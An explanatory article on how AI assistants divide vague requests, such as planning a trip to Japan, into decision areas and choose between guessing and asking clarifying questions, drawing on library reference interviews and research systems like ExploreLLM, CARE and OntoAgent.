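# How AI assistants break a vague request into areas and ask clarifying questions

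## What makes a request vague, and the ways an assistant can respond

People often ask an AI assistant (a program such as ChatGPT or Claude that takes requests in ordinary language) for something without giving all the details the right result depends on. One example is "Help me plan a trip to Japan." A good plan for a couple with two weeks in April would be a poor fit for a parent with small children and five days in August, and useless to someone who already has flights and hotels and only wants to know which rail pass to buy. The assistant needs to know when the person is going, for how long, with whom, on what budget and for what purpose. It also needs to know whether "plan" means a day-by-day itinerary, a rough route or actual bookings.

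An assistant can handle a vague request by identifying the few broad areas in which acceptable results could differ, such as budget or purpose, and asking the user about the ones that matter. A clarifying question is one the assistant asks to learn what result the user wants. Alternatively, the assistant can attempt an answer immediately, state its assumptions, and let the user object. Neither approach suits every request, and the better choice depends largely on why the request is incomplete.

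### Ambiguous requests, underspecified requests and unformed intent

A request is vague if it leaves open something that would change the right result. (Philosophers use the word more narrowly, for terms with borderline cases such as "bald" or "heap".) A request can be short without being vague. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted information from well-specified workplace and programming tasks, then ran AI agents several times on each shortened version. Some deletions made every run fail, and some made the results vary from run to run. Others did no harm, because the agents reliably inferred what was missing. Some deletions also left no visible gap. Without the age range, for example, "Find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes a request for all users, and no assistant could tell from the wording that anything was missing.

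A vague request is ambiguous if it can be interpreted in two or more distinct ways. *CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about 12,000 test questions, gives the example "Tell me about the source of Nile", which could concern the river or a board game of that name. An underspecified request has one interpretation but lacks details. "Suggest me some gifts for my mother", from the same collection, has a clear meaning, but answering it well requires knowing something about the mother. The entry *Ambiguity* (2011) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same distinction with a speaker who has sisters in New York, Kingston and Toronto and announces a visit to one of them. The words are clear, but the listener doesn't know which city the speaker will visit. Context often supplies missing details without anyone noticing. Someone who says "I ordered filet mignon"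 doesn't specify whether the meat should be raw or cooked, but a butcher will know to provide it raw and a waiter will know to bring it cooked.

A user with unformed intent has not yet decided what they want, so there is no hidden answer for the assistant to find. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for a personal essay about a hard lesson and gets a neutral, formal draft. It feels wrong, so the user suggests "maybe a unique tone?" The assistant asks what kind, but the user has no idea. One draft is too emotional and the next too distant. The user realises only after several more turns that they want something restrained in feeling but still revealing.

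The Japan request can be all three at once. "Plan" can mean more than one thing, the dates are missing, and the traveller may not yet know whether they want to spend the time in cities or in the mountains.

Researchers do not use these labels consistently. Zhang, Qin and colleagues classify the gift request as ambiguous, while Pu and colleagues use "underspecification" only for requests that an agent cannot fulfil at all without the missing information. In *Disambiguation in Conversational Question Answering in the Era of LLMs and Agents*, a survey of the field, Tanjim, In and colleagues (2025) describe a test question that two research teams classified differently. The question is about the "real name" of Gwen Stacy in a Spider-Man film, which could mean the actress's name or the character's. One team treated this as a missing detail, and the other as a gap between what the words literally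 mean and what the user probably meant.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out that people tend to leave out what seems obvious to them, though it may not be obvious to the assistant. Others do not know enough to say more. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied how three junior researchers reworded their questions over two weeks of using a deep research agent, an assistant that searches through many steps and writes a long report with citations. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked the scope (a period, place or population), 37% the proper technical term, and 33% the user's preferences about the answer. Three people in technical fields are too small a sample to establish those proportions, but the missing terms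 matter because people cannot include a term they do not know, however careful they are.

When a request is ambiguous or underspecified, the user already knows the answer to a clarifying question, such as whether they meant the river or the game, or when their holiday starts. When their intent is unformed, the same sort of question may get no answer, or it may help them form a preference. A traveller who has never heard of a ryokan, a traditional Japanese inn, cannot say whether they want to stay in one, but they may discover that they do if the assistant explains what it is and asks. *AcCoRD* (2026), a test of how well assistants work with users, calls this a "triggered" preference and gives the example of a shopper who wants running shoes with carbon-fibre plates only after learning that they exist.

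*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) offers some evidence from real people for this distinction. The study asked 25 participants to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten features, from price to neckline. Participants could answer directly, ask to see examples, or ask for an explanation. All 25 needed examples or an explanation for at least one feature, and which features they needed help with varied from person to person, with the exception of gender. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation. The study was small, the purchase was imaginary, and participants who stated a preference might not have been happy with the sweater later. Still, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that users already know everything they want and only need to be asked.

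### Five ways to respond

The simplest response is to guess silently. Asked about Japan, the assistant writes a ten-day itinerary through Tokyo, Kyoto and Osaka for two adults on a medium budget, without mentioning that it assumed these details. A silent guess is often fine. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) notes that many ambiguous sentences have one dominant reading. For example, "She's from Boston" almost never refers to Boston, Georgia. But assistants also guess silently when no reading dominates. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that language models, the systems these assistants run on, could often identify a question as ambiguous when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered such questions directly when not asked to judge them. Giving the models retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask for clarification.

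The assistant can instead guess and state its assumptions. It produces the same itinerary but first says that it has assumed two adults, ten days and a spring visit, and invites corrections. The user can read this in a few seconds and easily catch a wrong guess, at least if they already know what they want. The guess itself is no more likely to be right. Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions and found that, in three of four conditions, answers with stated assumptions lost more quality than answers that showed no awareness of a gap. However, the agents themselves determined which questions fell into which group, and Wen and colleagues suggest that they may have stated assumptions mostly where the gap was serious. If so, the comparison is weak evidence on whether stating an assumption helps or hurts.

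A third option is to answer several readings at once. For Japan, the assistant might sketch a one-week city trip and a two-week tour and let the user pick. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a model to do this in a fixed format that pairs each reading with its answer. Given "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", the model should return one database query that applies the budget to both genres and another that applies it only to thrillers. The format works well when there are few readings. Saparina and Lapata expected at most five, and suggest that a clarifying question may be more appropriate when there are more. Underspecified requests quickly exceed that limit, since three trip lengths, three budgets and four kinds of travelling party make 36 versions of the Japan trip.

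Sometimes the assistant can look up the missing fact. If the user has given it access to their email, it can find the dates in the flight confirmation, and a web search will show when the cherry trees usually flower. It may also find the answer earlier in the conversation. Tanjim and colleagues give the example of "How many do I have?", which an assistant can rewrite as a question about segments (groups of customers) because the user has just asked what a segment is. But no search will show whether this traveller would rather see temples or ski. Wen and colleagues argue that agents need to learn to distinguish what more searching can settle from what only the user can supply. When details were missing, the agents they tested searched more widely but did not make more use of what they found when choosing the next search.

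Finally, the assistant can ask, "How long do you have, and what do you most want from the trip?" Tanjim and colleagues rate this as the response with no risk if the assistant has misread the user, since the user sees the misunderstanding before the assistant acts on it. They rate the risk as low for answering several interpretations and high for rewriting the request without telling the user. Their rating doesn't cover the drawbacks of asking. Pu and colleagues list three for agents on long tasks: the interruption, the wait for a reply, and the user's loss of confidence in an agent that asks too much.

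The best response depends on the situation. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* that a list of alternatives is awkward on a small screen or when read aloud to a driver, while a user at a desk may prefer one long answer over a back-and-forth conversation. An assistant can also combine responses. When planning a trip, it might check the calendar for dates, ask about the purpose of the trip, and say that it is assuming a medium budget. AI companies give their assistants different rules for choosing how to respond.

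### The reference interview

Librarians faced the same problem long before AI assistants. A reference librarian discusses a reader's question with them before searching, in what the profession calls a reference interview. The classic account is Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968). Taylor taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians and information specialists, who mostly served engineers, scientists and other professionals. He also had about twenty undergraduates record their own searches.

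Taylor described four levels through which a need for information passes:

- the visceral need, perhaps only a vague dissatisfaction that the person could not put into words;
- the conscious need, a rambling mental description of an area of doubt;
- the formalized need, a clear statement of the question;
- the compromised need, the question as the person recasts it to fit what they think the library can deliver.

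The librarian usually hears the last of these and has to work backwards from it. One request for a copy of *Aviation Week* turned out to be the start of a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. A request can therefore be specific and still be a poor guide to what the person needs. Similarly, somebody who asks an assistant for the price of a seven-day rail pass may need help planning a whole trip.

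To work out what a person needed, the librarians sought five kinds of information: the subject, the person's motive and objective, their background, how the question relates to the way the library organises its files, and what sort of answer they would accept. This is an early list of areas, and most of it applies to the Japan trip. The assistant would ask which parts of the country interest the traveller, why they are going, whether they have been before, and whether they expect a timetable or a few ideas. The item about files corresponds to what the assistant can do, such as whether it can make bookings or only suggest them.

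Taylor thought motive was probably the most critical of the five, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. This is useful when intent is unformed, since a user who cannot say which cities to visit can still say what the trip is for. None of the three categories that Wen and colleagues drew from their logs covers motive, though their method could only detect what users eventually typed into a question.

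Some of the librarians made a brief search partway through their questions and came back with a sample to check whether it was what the person meant, so attempting something first and asking about it afterwards is also an old practice. Taylor had no measurements of how well any of this worked, and said that quantitative data did not exist. His paper still had a large influence. Tyckoson (2015), in *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries: A Timeless Topic in a Timeless Article*, reports that it has been a staple of library school courses and that citations to it rose over the decades.

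### Simulated users, satisfaction and task completion

Many measurements of AI assistants involve no human user. Hiring people to hold thousands of conversations is slow and expensive, so researchers often use a simulated user, which is a language model given a hidden goal and told to answer the assistant's questions as a person with that goal would. Berant and colleagues had a program pick one reading of an ambiguous question at random and pass it to the simulated user, which had to answer clarifying questions without giving the reading away. Pu and colleagues gave their simulated user the original task and the details that had been deleted from it. It answered questions about those details and told the agent to use its best judgment about everything else.

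A simulated user of this kind never gets bored and always knows the answer, which makes an assistant that asks a lot of questions look better than it should. Kim and colleagues built one that behaves more like a person with unformed intent. It holds a tree of wishes running from broad to specific, and it can voice a specific wish only after the assistant has brought it up or produced something that satisfies it. If it knows only that it wants a poem about a pet, it can't answer "What type of pet?", but a draft about a cat may help it voice a more specific wish. Because the wishes are in the tree from the start, this simulated user can't show how an assistant influences what people want. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real users may form their wishes entirely during the conversation, which would give the assistant more of that influence.

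Researchers then judge the outcome in two ways. User satisfaction is how the user rates the exchange or the result, and measuring it properly requires real people. Kim and colleagues had 75 crowdworkers complete writing tasks with unnamed models. Task completion is whether the result meets the task's requirements, regardless of the user's rating. Pu and colleagues give an agent three attempts and count a success if at least one meets every criterion. Saracay and colleagues test shopping assistants on simulated users and count a success only if the user picks the intended item from a list of five. An assistant therefore fails if it finds the right boots but the user cannot yet recognise them.

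A response can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. When Wen and colleagues removed details from research questions, the resulting reports covered less of what the original questions called for, but their citations supported the claims about as well as before. A reader could be pleased with a well-sourced report that answers a broader question than the one they had in mind. A traveller might find six questions about a trip to Japan tiresome and still end up with a trip that suits them.

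## What an area is, and what it is not

An area is one broad way in which acceptable results could differ and which the user could decide. Useful clarifying questions each concern an area, so whether six questions are too many depends on what they ask about. For a trip to Japan, budget is an area because £1,500 and £6,000 call for different itineraries and the traveller can say which is closer to what they want to spend.

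Something is an area only if a plausible change in the user's answer would change the result while the rest of the request stays the same. The user must also have a say in it. Whether a traveller cares about seeing the cherry blossom is an area. The flowering dates also affect the itinerary, but they aren't an area because the traveller doesn't decide them and the assistant can look them up.

A user can settle an area by reporting something they already know, such as their travel dates, or by deciding on the spot. How broad an area has to be depends on the request. Bed size is too narrow to be an area for a two-week itinerary, but it could be one if the traveller only wanted one hotel room.

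### Readings, subtasks, options and side topics

A reading is a complete interpretation of an ambiguous request. In a request to plan a trip, "plan" might mean writing an itinerary or making bookings. Readings differ from areas, although both affect the result and the user can settle both. A single plan reflects the traveller's choices in several areas, such as budget, length and purpose, but it follows only one reading. The reading also determines which areas there are. Someone who wants bookings has to decide about seats and cancellation terms, which don't arise for a rough route.

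A subtask is a piece of work, such as checking train times or comparing hotels. An assistant needs to know its subtasks, but they are a poor source of questions. "Shall I compare hotels?" will probably get a yes, and the assistant still won't know what kind of hotel to look for. One area can also affect several subtasks, as budget affects flights, hotels and meals.

An option is one of the choices within an area. Accommodation is an area, and a ryokan is an option within it. An assistant that confuses the two may ask "Do you want to stay in a ryokan?", but a "no" still leaves hotels, hostels and rented flats open.

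Some topics would interest the user without changing the result. In *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations*, Aliannejadi, Zamani and colleagues (2019) imagine a user who types "sigir 2019", the name of a conference. The system gives the submission deadline and asks whether the user wants to know where the conference will be held. The offer may be helpful, but the user's reply doesn't change the deadline. In *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification*, Zamani, Mitra and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction for a panel in Microsoft's Bing search engine that shows a clarifying question with two to five clickable answers. Those answers have to clarify the current search, whereas suggested searches may be follow-ups to it.

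Language models can ask about the wrong area. Zhang and colleagues examined 400 clarifying questions from ChatGPT that had failed to help. When the original request lacked a detail, about 52% of the failed questions addressed the wrong aspect of the request. ChatGPT made the same mistake with other kinds of request. When asked for the dry mass of a seed of "Dicent canadensis", it asked whether the user meant an average seed or a particular one. It should have asked about the name, which might have been a misspelling. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now old, so the percentage is weak evidence about current assistants.

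### Facet, aspect and subtopic

Search researchers have three terms that come close to "area", and they use them inconsistently. Later work on clarifying questions took its definitions of ambiguous and faceted queries from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), where research groups test search systems on shared tasks. *Overview of the TREC 2009 Web Track*, by Clarke, Craswell and Soboroff, describes 50 queries, each with a set of subtopics for the different things a user might want. "The current" is ambiguous, and its subtopics are the homepages of a Minnesota radio programme, two newspapers and a magazine. "Volvo" is faceted, and its subtopics are the company's homepage, reviews of the XC90 car, lorries for sale, dealers and parts. The organisers assumed that a user wants only one interpretation of an ambiguous query but may want several aspects of a faceted one.

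The five Volvo subtopics are not areas but something closer to complete requests, and some combine options from different areas. "Reviews of the XC90" combines a vehicle with a kind of information, so the areas are which vehicle the user means and what they want to know or do about it. Subtopics suited the TREC task, which was to rank pages so that together they covered many needs. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, who tested a method on that task, likewise treat an aspect as something a document can satisfy more or less well. A search engine can cover several aspects on one page of results without asking the user anything.

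"Facet" can mean either an area or an option. In *iFacetSum* (2021), a tool for exploring collections of documents, a facet is a type of attribute with a set of values. For example, "Nebraska" is a value of the facet "Entities". *Exploratory Analysis of Highly Heterogeneous Document Collections* (2013) uses the word the same way, with brand and price in online shops as examples. This kind of facet is nearly an area, but it describes the items in a collection and may make no difference to a particular request. In *Analyzing Coherency in Facet-based Clarification Prompt Generation for Search* (2024), facets are the clickable answers to a clarifying question, so they are options.

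Imran and Damevski (2022), in *Using Clarification Questions to Improve Software Developers' Web Search*, define facets as "dimensions of meaning", but list "Linux", "Windows" and "Mac OS" as facets of the search "java eclipse download". Aliannejadi and colleagues call every subtopic a facet, even when the query is ambiguous, so some of their facets are competing readings of the query. A count of facets therefore means little unless readers know what the researchers counted. *Clarifying the Path to User Satisfaction* (2024) reports that clarifying questions were more useful for faceted queries, which are missing details, than for ambiguous ones, which have competing readings.

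### What makes a good set of areas

An area can be sound on its own and still belong to a poor set. A good set meets five tests:

- together, the areas cover what matters to the result;
- they overlap little, so the user doesn't have to give the same information twice;
- each one would change the result;
- the user understands each one;
- there are few of them.

Decision analysts, who help people choose by comparing alternatives on several attributes, have similar requirements. *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) proposes that attributes should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, wanted a method that needed as few questions as possible, all of them reasonable for the decision maker to consider.

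It is hard to meet all five tests, and especially hard to cover everything with a short list. Zamani and colleagues had three trained annotators look through several pages of results for each of 2,000 searches and then rate the panel Bing had offered, which was a question with up to five answers. A "Good" panel had to meet every criterion, including coverage, diversity and understandability. Only 6.4% did, and 86.5% were "Fair", mostly because the annotators could think of an intent that the panel didn't cover. They were rating the answers to a single question, and the limit of five made omissions likely, but a short list of areas has the same problem. The TREC organisers settled for sets of three to eight subtopics per query that were "representative, not exhaustive", and avoided strange interpretations as far as they could.

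Covering everything also conflicts with the test that each area should change the result. Wheelchair access makes no difference to most itineraries, but it determines nearly everything for a few travellers. If the assistant always asks about it, most people get a pointless question, but never asking could ruin the trip for someone who needs it.

Merging areas makes the list shorter but can make it harder to understand. "Travel style" could replace budget, pace and accommodation, but a "relaxed" trip might mean late breakfasts to one traveller and expensive hotels to another. Removing overlap can have the same effect. Imran and Damevski compiled common questions for software developers, including one about which development environment they use and another about any specific tool, framework or library. Eclipse is both a development environment and a tool, so a developer could give the same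 answer twice. A single question about "your software" would avoid the overlap, but the developer might not know what to include.

A user may not understand an area even when it changes the result. Another common question is whether the developer is interested in 32-bit or 64-bit architecture. The answer can determine which download will run, but many computer users wouldn't know it.

### Hard cases

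The request "Java eclipse download" has two clear areas, the operating system and the software version. Both affect which file is right, and most developers could specify them. A website can often detect the operating system from the user's browser, so the assistant may not need to ask about it. The operating system is still an area, because the user might want the file for a different computer.

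"What is the meaning of Smart?", a test question from Zhang and colleagues, has two readings, because "Smart" could be the adjective or a brand name. Someone who wants a definition of the adjective has no use for a partial answer about the brand, and no single result combines the two. The assistant should ask which one the user means, but asking this doesn't break the request into areas, because any areas fall within a single reading.

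Budget and length of stay are both areas of the Japan trip, but a traveller may be unable to settle one without the other. A budget of £2,000 comes to £200 a day over ten days and £400 a day over five. Keeney defines one kind of independence between attributes, called preferential independence. Two attributes are preferentially independent of the rest if a person's preferences between combinations of the two, with the rest held fixed, don't depend on the levels at which the rest are fixed. If a traveller would choose ten nights in hostels over five in good hotels for a hiking holiday, but the reverse for a honeymoon, then number of nights and hotel standard are not preferentially independent of the trip's purpose.

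Independence matters because it reduces what one has to ask. If enough pairs meet this condition, along with a related one about choices under risk, Keeney shows that one can describe the person's preferences with n separate functions, one for each attribute, and n weights. In the simplest case the value of a result is a weighted sum:

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ)

When attributes are independent, the number of things to find out grows with the number of attributes, much more slowly than the number of combinations. A traveller can then answer three short questions about length, budget and party. If the areas depend on one another, the traveller may have to compare whole trips. An assistant can sometimes avoid this by asking for a daily budget instead of a total, or by asking for the budget first and then offering lengths that fit it. Keeney also thought that treating attributes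 as independent could be a good approximation when the conditions for independence did not hold exactly.

An area can also be one the user never thought of. When Bing asked "What version of Windows are you looking for?", users clicked on Windows 10 more than ten times as often as on the other versions. Zamani and colleagues infer that these users had assumed one version and noticed the ambiguity only after searching. Click records can't confirm this, but the users were evidently able to answer the question.

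The assistant needs to explain other unforeseen areas before asking about them. A vegetarian planning a first visit to Japan may not know that many soups there contain fish stock. If learning this would not change what they eat, fish stock is not an area of their request.

### Two collections made by hand

Language models can now propose areas in seconds, but researchers used to have people compile the material by hand. Aliannejadi and colleagues built a dataset called Qulac (from "questions for lack of clarity") on 198 TREC queries, 141 faceted and 57 ambiguous, with 762 facets in total, about four per query. For each query, two crowdworkers scanned three pages of search results, or the search engine's automatic completions if the results didn't help, and each wrote six questions. Two expert annotators then marked the invalid and duplicate questions, matched the others to facets, and wrote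 new questions for facets that needed them.

This produced 2,639 questions. Other workers each received a query and a facet, and answered one question as if the facet were what they wanted. Qulac contains 10,277 of these question-answer pairs. For the query "euclid", one facet is information on the Greek mathematician, and one question is "Do you want a biography?" The facet is a reading of the query, and the question offers one option within an area that Qulac does not list, the kind of information wanted.

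Imran and Damevski worked with 200 searches about the Java programming language from Bing's records. Four experienced developers used the top ten results and autocomplete suggestions for each search to identify facets, then wrote clarifying questions to bring them out. The developers found 1,577 facets and wrote 741 questions, with medians of eight facets and four questions per search.

Much of that gap comes from grouping. "Linux", "Windows" and "Mac OS" are three facets, but one question about the operating system covers them all. An assistant that treated every facet as an area would have about eight things to ask about, and grouping roughly halves that number.

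Four is still not an exact count of the areas, because annotators could write several questions for one facet, and some questions offered only one option, such as "Do you want an example of this API?" Some facets were also groups, such as "maven, gradle", two tools for building software. Qulac, by contrast, has more questions than facets, with about 13 questions and four facets per query, largely because each worker had to write six questions.

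Two of the annotators then grouped similar questions across searches. For example, they merged several questions about examples into "What type of document are you interested in?", whose possible answers included examples, documentation and tutorials. They reduced 592 of the 741 questions to 16 common ones that could be used for many searches. The other 149 were too specific to group, such as whether a developer looking for a binary search method wanted a recursive solution.

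A more general list has a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues sorted incomplete requests by whether they lacked a person's details, a time, a place or something else. "Something else" was the largest group, with 1,255 of 3,283 requests.

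## How systems find the areas

People who compile areas by hand read search results and use what they know about the subject. Automatic systems rely on much the same sources. A language model can propose areas from what it learned in training, a program can extract them from documents or search records, and a developer can store an outline of a subject for the assistant to work through. Most of these systems produce subtasks, options or questions rather than areas in the strict sense, and a further step has to turn those into a short list of things worth asking the user.

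### Prompting a model to split the request

The simplest method is to ask a language model to break the request up. Ma, Mishra and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond ChatBots*, built a prototype called ExploreLLM that does this with GPT-4. The user types a request and can add a few words about themselves. ExploreLLM puts both into a prompt asking for a list of easier sub-tasks, then displays each sub-task as a card under the request, in a two-level tree. When the user opens a card, a second prompt asks the model for a recommendation and at least five options, and the user ticks the ones they like. Later prompts include those choices. At the end, the user can press a button to get a written summary.

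In one example, a user who liked art and ramen asked for a trip to Tokyo. ExploreLLM produced eight cards, including the dates and length of the trip, art museums, ramen restaurants, flights, travel documents, "available and affordable accommodations", and daily itineraries built around galleries and ramen shops. Most of these are subtasks, and only the card about dates and length is close to an area. The assistant can look up the travel documents, the itinerary card overlaps with the museum and restaurant cards, and "affordable" is a guess about the budget. Users give their preferences one level down, by ticking options, or in the box about themselves, where they have to think of everything unaided.

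Eight people each planned a trip twice, once with ExploreLLM and once with ChatGPT. They had five minutes for each attempt and thought aloud as they worked. Ma and colleagues looked for themes in the transcripts and collected no scores. One participant liked seeing the different aspects of the trip at the start, because otherwise "I feel like I will miss things." Another wanted to delete cards that seemed alike. A third thought that ExploreLLM, besides listing the pieces of the trip, should have asked about airline miles and memberships, as a travel agent would, and complained, "I hate having to remember what to tell it."

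ExploreLLM also differed from ChatGPT in its cards, tick boxes, preference box and summary, so the participants' comments can't show how much dividing the task contributed. A sensible division also doesn't prevent later mistakes. When one participant asked for help travelling to a 2023 conference, ExploreLLM correctly made finding the location the first step. But it looked for the location of the 2022 conference, got that wrong too, and carried the error into the hotel search.

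### Tracking what is still unknown

A list drawn up at the start goes out of date as soon as the user answers a question. CARE, which Peng, Qin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Navigating the Unknown*, keeps a running record of what the user wants and checks after each answer whether it has enough. It consists of five components, each of them GPT-4o with its own instructions. Given "Plan a 5-day trip to Hawaii", they work as follows:

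1. The milestone component checks whether the record is complete enough for a plan. If it isn't, this component sets a goal, such as finding out the user's hotel preferences.
2. The needs component records what the user has stated (Hawaii, five days), infers what else might matter for the current goal, such as being near the sights or having a gym, and drafts questions about it.
3. The ranking component groups the questions by theme and puts simple, general ones first.
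4. The inquiry component simplifies the wording, adds suggested answers such as "Hotel or Airbnb?", and records the replies.
5. Once the milestone component judges the record sufficient, the solution component writes the plan and marks which need each part of it serves.

The goals in the first step are the closest thing CARE has to areas. Users see what CARE has recorded about them in a panel beside the conversation, and when they change, add or delete entries, CARE rewrites the plan. CARE hides its drafted questions to avoid distracting users, so they can't remove a topic before CARE asks about it.

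Peng and colleagues asked 22 people, most of them master's students, to try CARE and an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot on two tasks, planning a trip and learning a skill. Sixteen preferred CARE, and its average rating over five questions was 4.20 out of 5, against 3.25 for the chatbot. The difference was clearest on two questions. Thirteen participants strongly agreed that CARE's interface helped them organise the task and reduced their mental effort, against one for the chatbot, and 14 strongly agreed that it inspired them to consider new aspects, against five. More participants agreed that CARE's answers matched their personal needs (19 against 11), but this difference was not statistically significant, nor were those in enjoyment and comprehensiveness. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that CARE helped people think than that it gave them better plans. Four participants found the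 number of questions excessive at times.

This study also tested a whole system. CARE differed from the ordinary chatbot in its panels, in how it chose questions, and in asking questions at all, since the chatbot tended to answer straight away. To isolate the effect of the division into goals, Peng and colleagues would have needed a third system with the same panels and an instruction to ask questions freely.

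### Extracting facets from documents and search logs

Search engines can also find areas in the pages they retrieve, which show how the possible results differ. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2023) trace the history of this approach in *A Comparative Study of Training Objectives for Clarification Facet Generation*. Some early systems relied on resources such as Wikipedia's categories, which worked poorly for the full range of web searches. QDMiner, one of the first to handle searches on any subject, looked for lists that recurred in the top search results and combined them. For example, if many pages about children's shoes list running, basketball and tennis shoes, shoppers probably differ in which sport they want shoes for.

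More recent systems train a language model to write a list of facets from the search query and short extracts from the top results. Ni and colleagues trained a small model called BART on more than 400,000 Bing queries, each with up to ten extracts and up to five reference facets. For "internet explorer", the reference facets are four versions of Windows, which are options within an area that the list doesn't name.

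Ni and colleagues compared five ways of training the model and tested them on 2,832 other queries. The facets seldom matched the reference list exactly. The exact-match score, which combines the share of generated facets that were right with the share of reference facets found, ranged from about 0.05 to 0.10, where 1 is perfect. This test is harsh because it gives no credit for good facets that the list omits. For example, one version of the model suggested the 32-bit and 64-bit editions of Internet Explorer, but the reference list had only Windows versions.

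The comparison is more useful as evidence about overlap between facets. When the model predicted each facet without seeing the others, its lists matched the references comparatively well but contained near-duplicates, such as "nike boys basketball shoes" and "basketball shoes" for "nike boys shoes". Most versions that wrote each facet after seeing the earlier ones produced more varied lists. Lists of two or three facets matched best, but only because the reference lists averaged between two and three, so this doesn't show how many areas an assistant should use. All five versions generated facets, so the experiment can't show whether facets help a system ask better questions.

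Retrieved pages can include distinctions that a language model never learned, such as the versions of a new product. They are less useful for finding areas that depend on the user's own circumstances. Pages about Japan cover regions and seasons well, but they won't show that the user is travelling with an elderly parent.

### Working through a stored outline

In specialised work the same areas come up repeatedly, so a developer can prepare them in advance. OntoAgent, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) present in *From Chat to Interview*, interviews people who want a website built. Its outline has three levels. Experts chose the broad aspects of a website at the top level, which are interaction, content and style. Each aspect contains dimensions such as search or login, and each dimension contains slots, the individual details to settle, such as how users can filter search results. Each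 slot has a candidate question.

A language model fills in the lower two levels by reading descriptions of other websites. It merges what it finds in each description into an existing dimension if one fits, and otherwise adds a new one. If two slots overlap, it keeps the shorter and more general one. If a description only mentions a feature, the candidate question is whether the user needs it, but if the description goes into detail, the question is open-ended.

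During the interview, OntoAgent scores the parts of the outline by their relevance to the user's first request. Before each question, it reranks the remaining slots using the answers so far, picks one, and has the language model write a question about it that fits the conversation. If the user says the site needs no login, it drops every slot under login. If several questions in a row about one aspect reveal no requirements, it asks whether the user has any other requirements of that kind and drops the aspect if the answer is no.

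Other systems store similar structures. *Prism* (Liao, Liao and Zhao, 2026) has prepared outlines for 429 common requests in 27 subject areas. If a new request matches one of these requests, the system reuses its outline. Otherwise, a model writes a new outline, using the most similar existing ones as examples. Researchers also build such structures as training material. Kim and colleagues made their trees of wishes by grouping related wishes and merging duplicates, and *IntentRL* (2026) uses a graph of questions in which the follow-up questions depend on the answer.

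The main test of OntoAgent used 101 website requests from *ReqElicitGym* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026). This test environment removes details from full website descriptions and counts how many an interviewer recovers from a simulated user, who reveals a detail when asked about it. On 33 real interviews, the simulated user's decisions about what to reveal agreed fairly well with those of the real users (0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

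Jin and colleagues compared OntoAgent with five ways of letting a model ask questions freely. They also started from plain GPT-5.1 and added OntoAgent's parts one at a time. The timing score below is higher when useful questions come early, with a maximum of 1.

| Interviewer | Missing details recovered | Timing score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-5.1 | 13% | 0.09 |
| Model reasons before each question | 8% | 0.19 |
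| LLMREI, long prompt | 38% | 0.09 |
| LLMREI, short prompt | 39% | 0.49 |
| Prompt based on common interviewer mistakes | 52% | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.1 with the outline | 41% | 0.34 |
| … and initial scoring | 58% | 0.37 |
| … and re-ranking before each question | 64% | 0.52 |
| … and dropping rejected branches (full OntoAgent) | 69% | 0.59 |

The step from 13% to 41% comes close to isolating the outline's effect, because the cases, the simulated user and the underlying model stayed the same. But plain GPT-5.1 was a weak interviewer. The short prompt from *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025) has three sentences and no outline, and tells the model to "Bombard the stakeholder with questions". It recovered 39%, almost as much as the outline's 41%. Some of the outline's gain may therefore have come from making the model more persistent, which a simpler prompt can also do.

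The outline also suited the test unusually well. Its three aspects are the same three categories ReqElicitGym uses to sort missing details, and the descriptions used to build it came from the same collection as the test cases. Jin and colleagues excluded the test cases themselves, so the outline didn't contain the answers, but it did direct the interviewer towards the kinds of detail the test counted. Nearly all of OntoAgent's advantage over the best alternative came from style, where it recovered 55% of the missing details and the alternative recovered 17%. OntoAgent led by 74% to 70% on interaction and trailed by one percentage point on content. An outline for a subject as broad as travel might not fit real requests so closely.

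OntoAgent also worked with six other language models, recovering between 55% and 68%. When Jin and colleagues built the outline from 15 descriptions of each type of website instead of five, coverage rose from 69% to 73%, but with 20 descriptions the timing score fell from 0.60 to 0.57. They suggest that a larger outline gives the agent more slots to choose from, which makes its early questions less focused.

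Six people with software backgrounds also played clients of a hair salon or a ski resort and rated four interviewers. They gave OntoAgent 5.87 out of 7 for effectiveness, against 5.11 for the next best. This comparison covers the full system and relies on very few raters.

### A general procedure

An assistant can combine these methods without any special software. For the Japan trip, the procedure might go like this:

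1. **Draft.** List a dozen or so ways in which good results could differ, using the request, any retrieved pages and a stored outline if there is one. The list might include season, dates, length, budget, purpose, pace, travelling companions, food, flights and weather.
2. **Merge overlaps.** Dates settle the season, so keep only dates.
3. **Drop what is already known.** If the flight confirmation is in the user's email, flights, dates and length can go. So can the weather, which the assistant can look up.
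4. **Rank.** For each remaining area, imagine two plausible answers and compare the plans that would follow. Purpose and companions change most of the itinerary, while food may change only a few meals.
5. **Cut to a few.** Ask about the top two or three and make assumptions about the rest.

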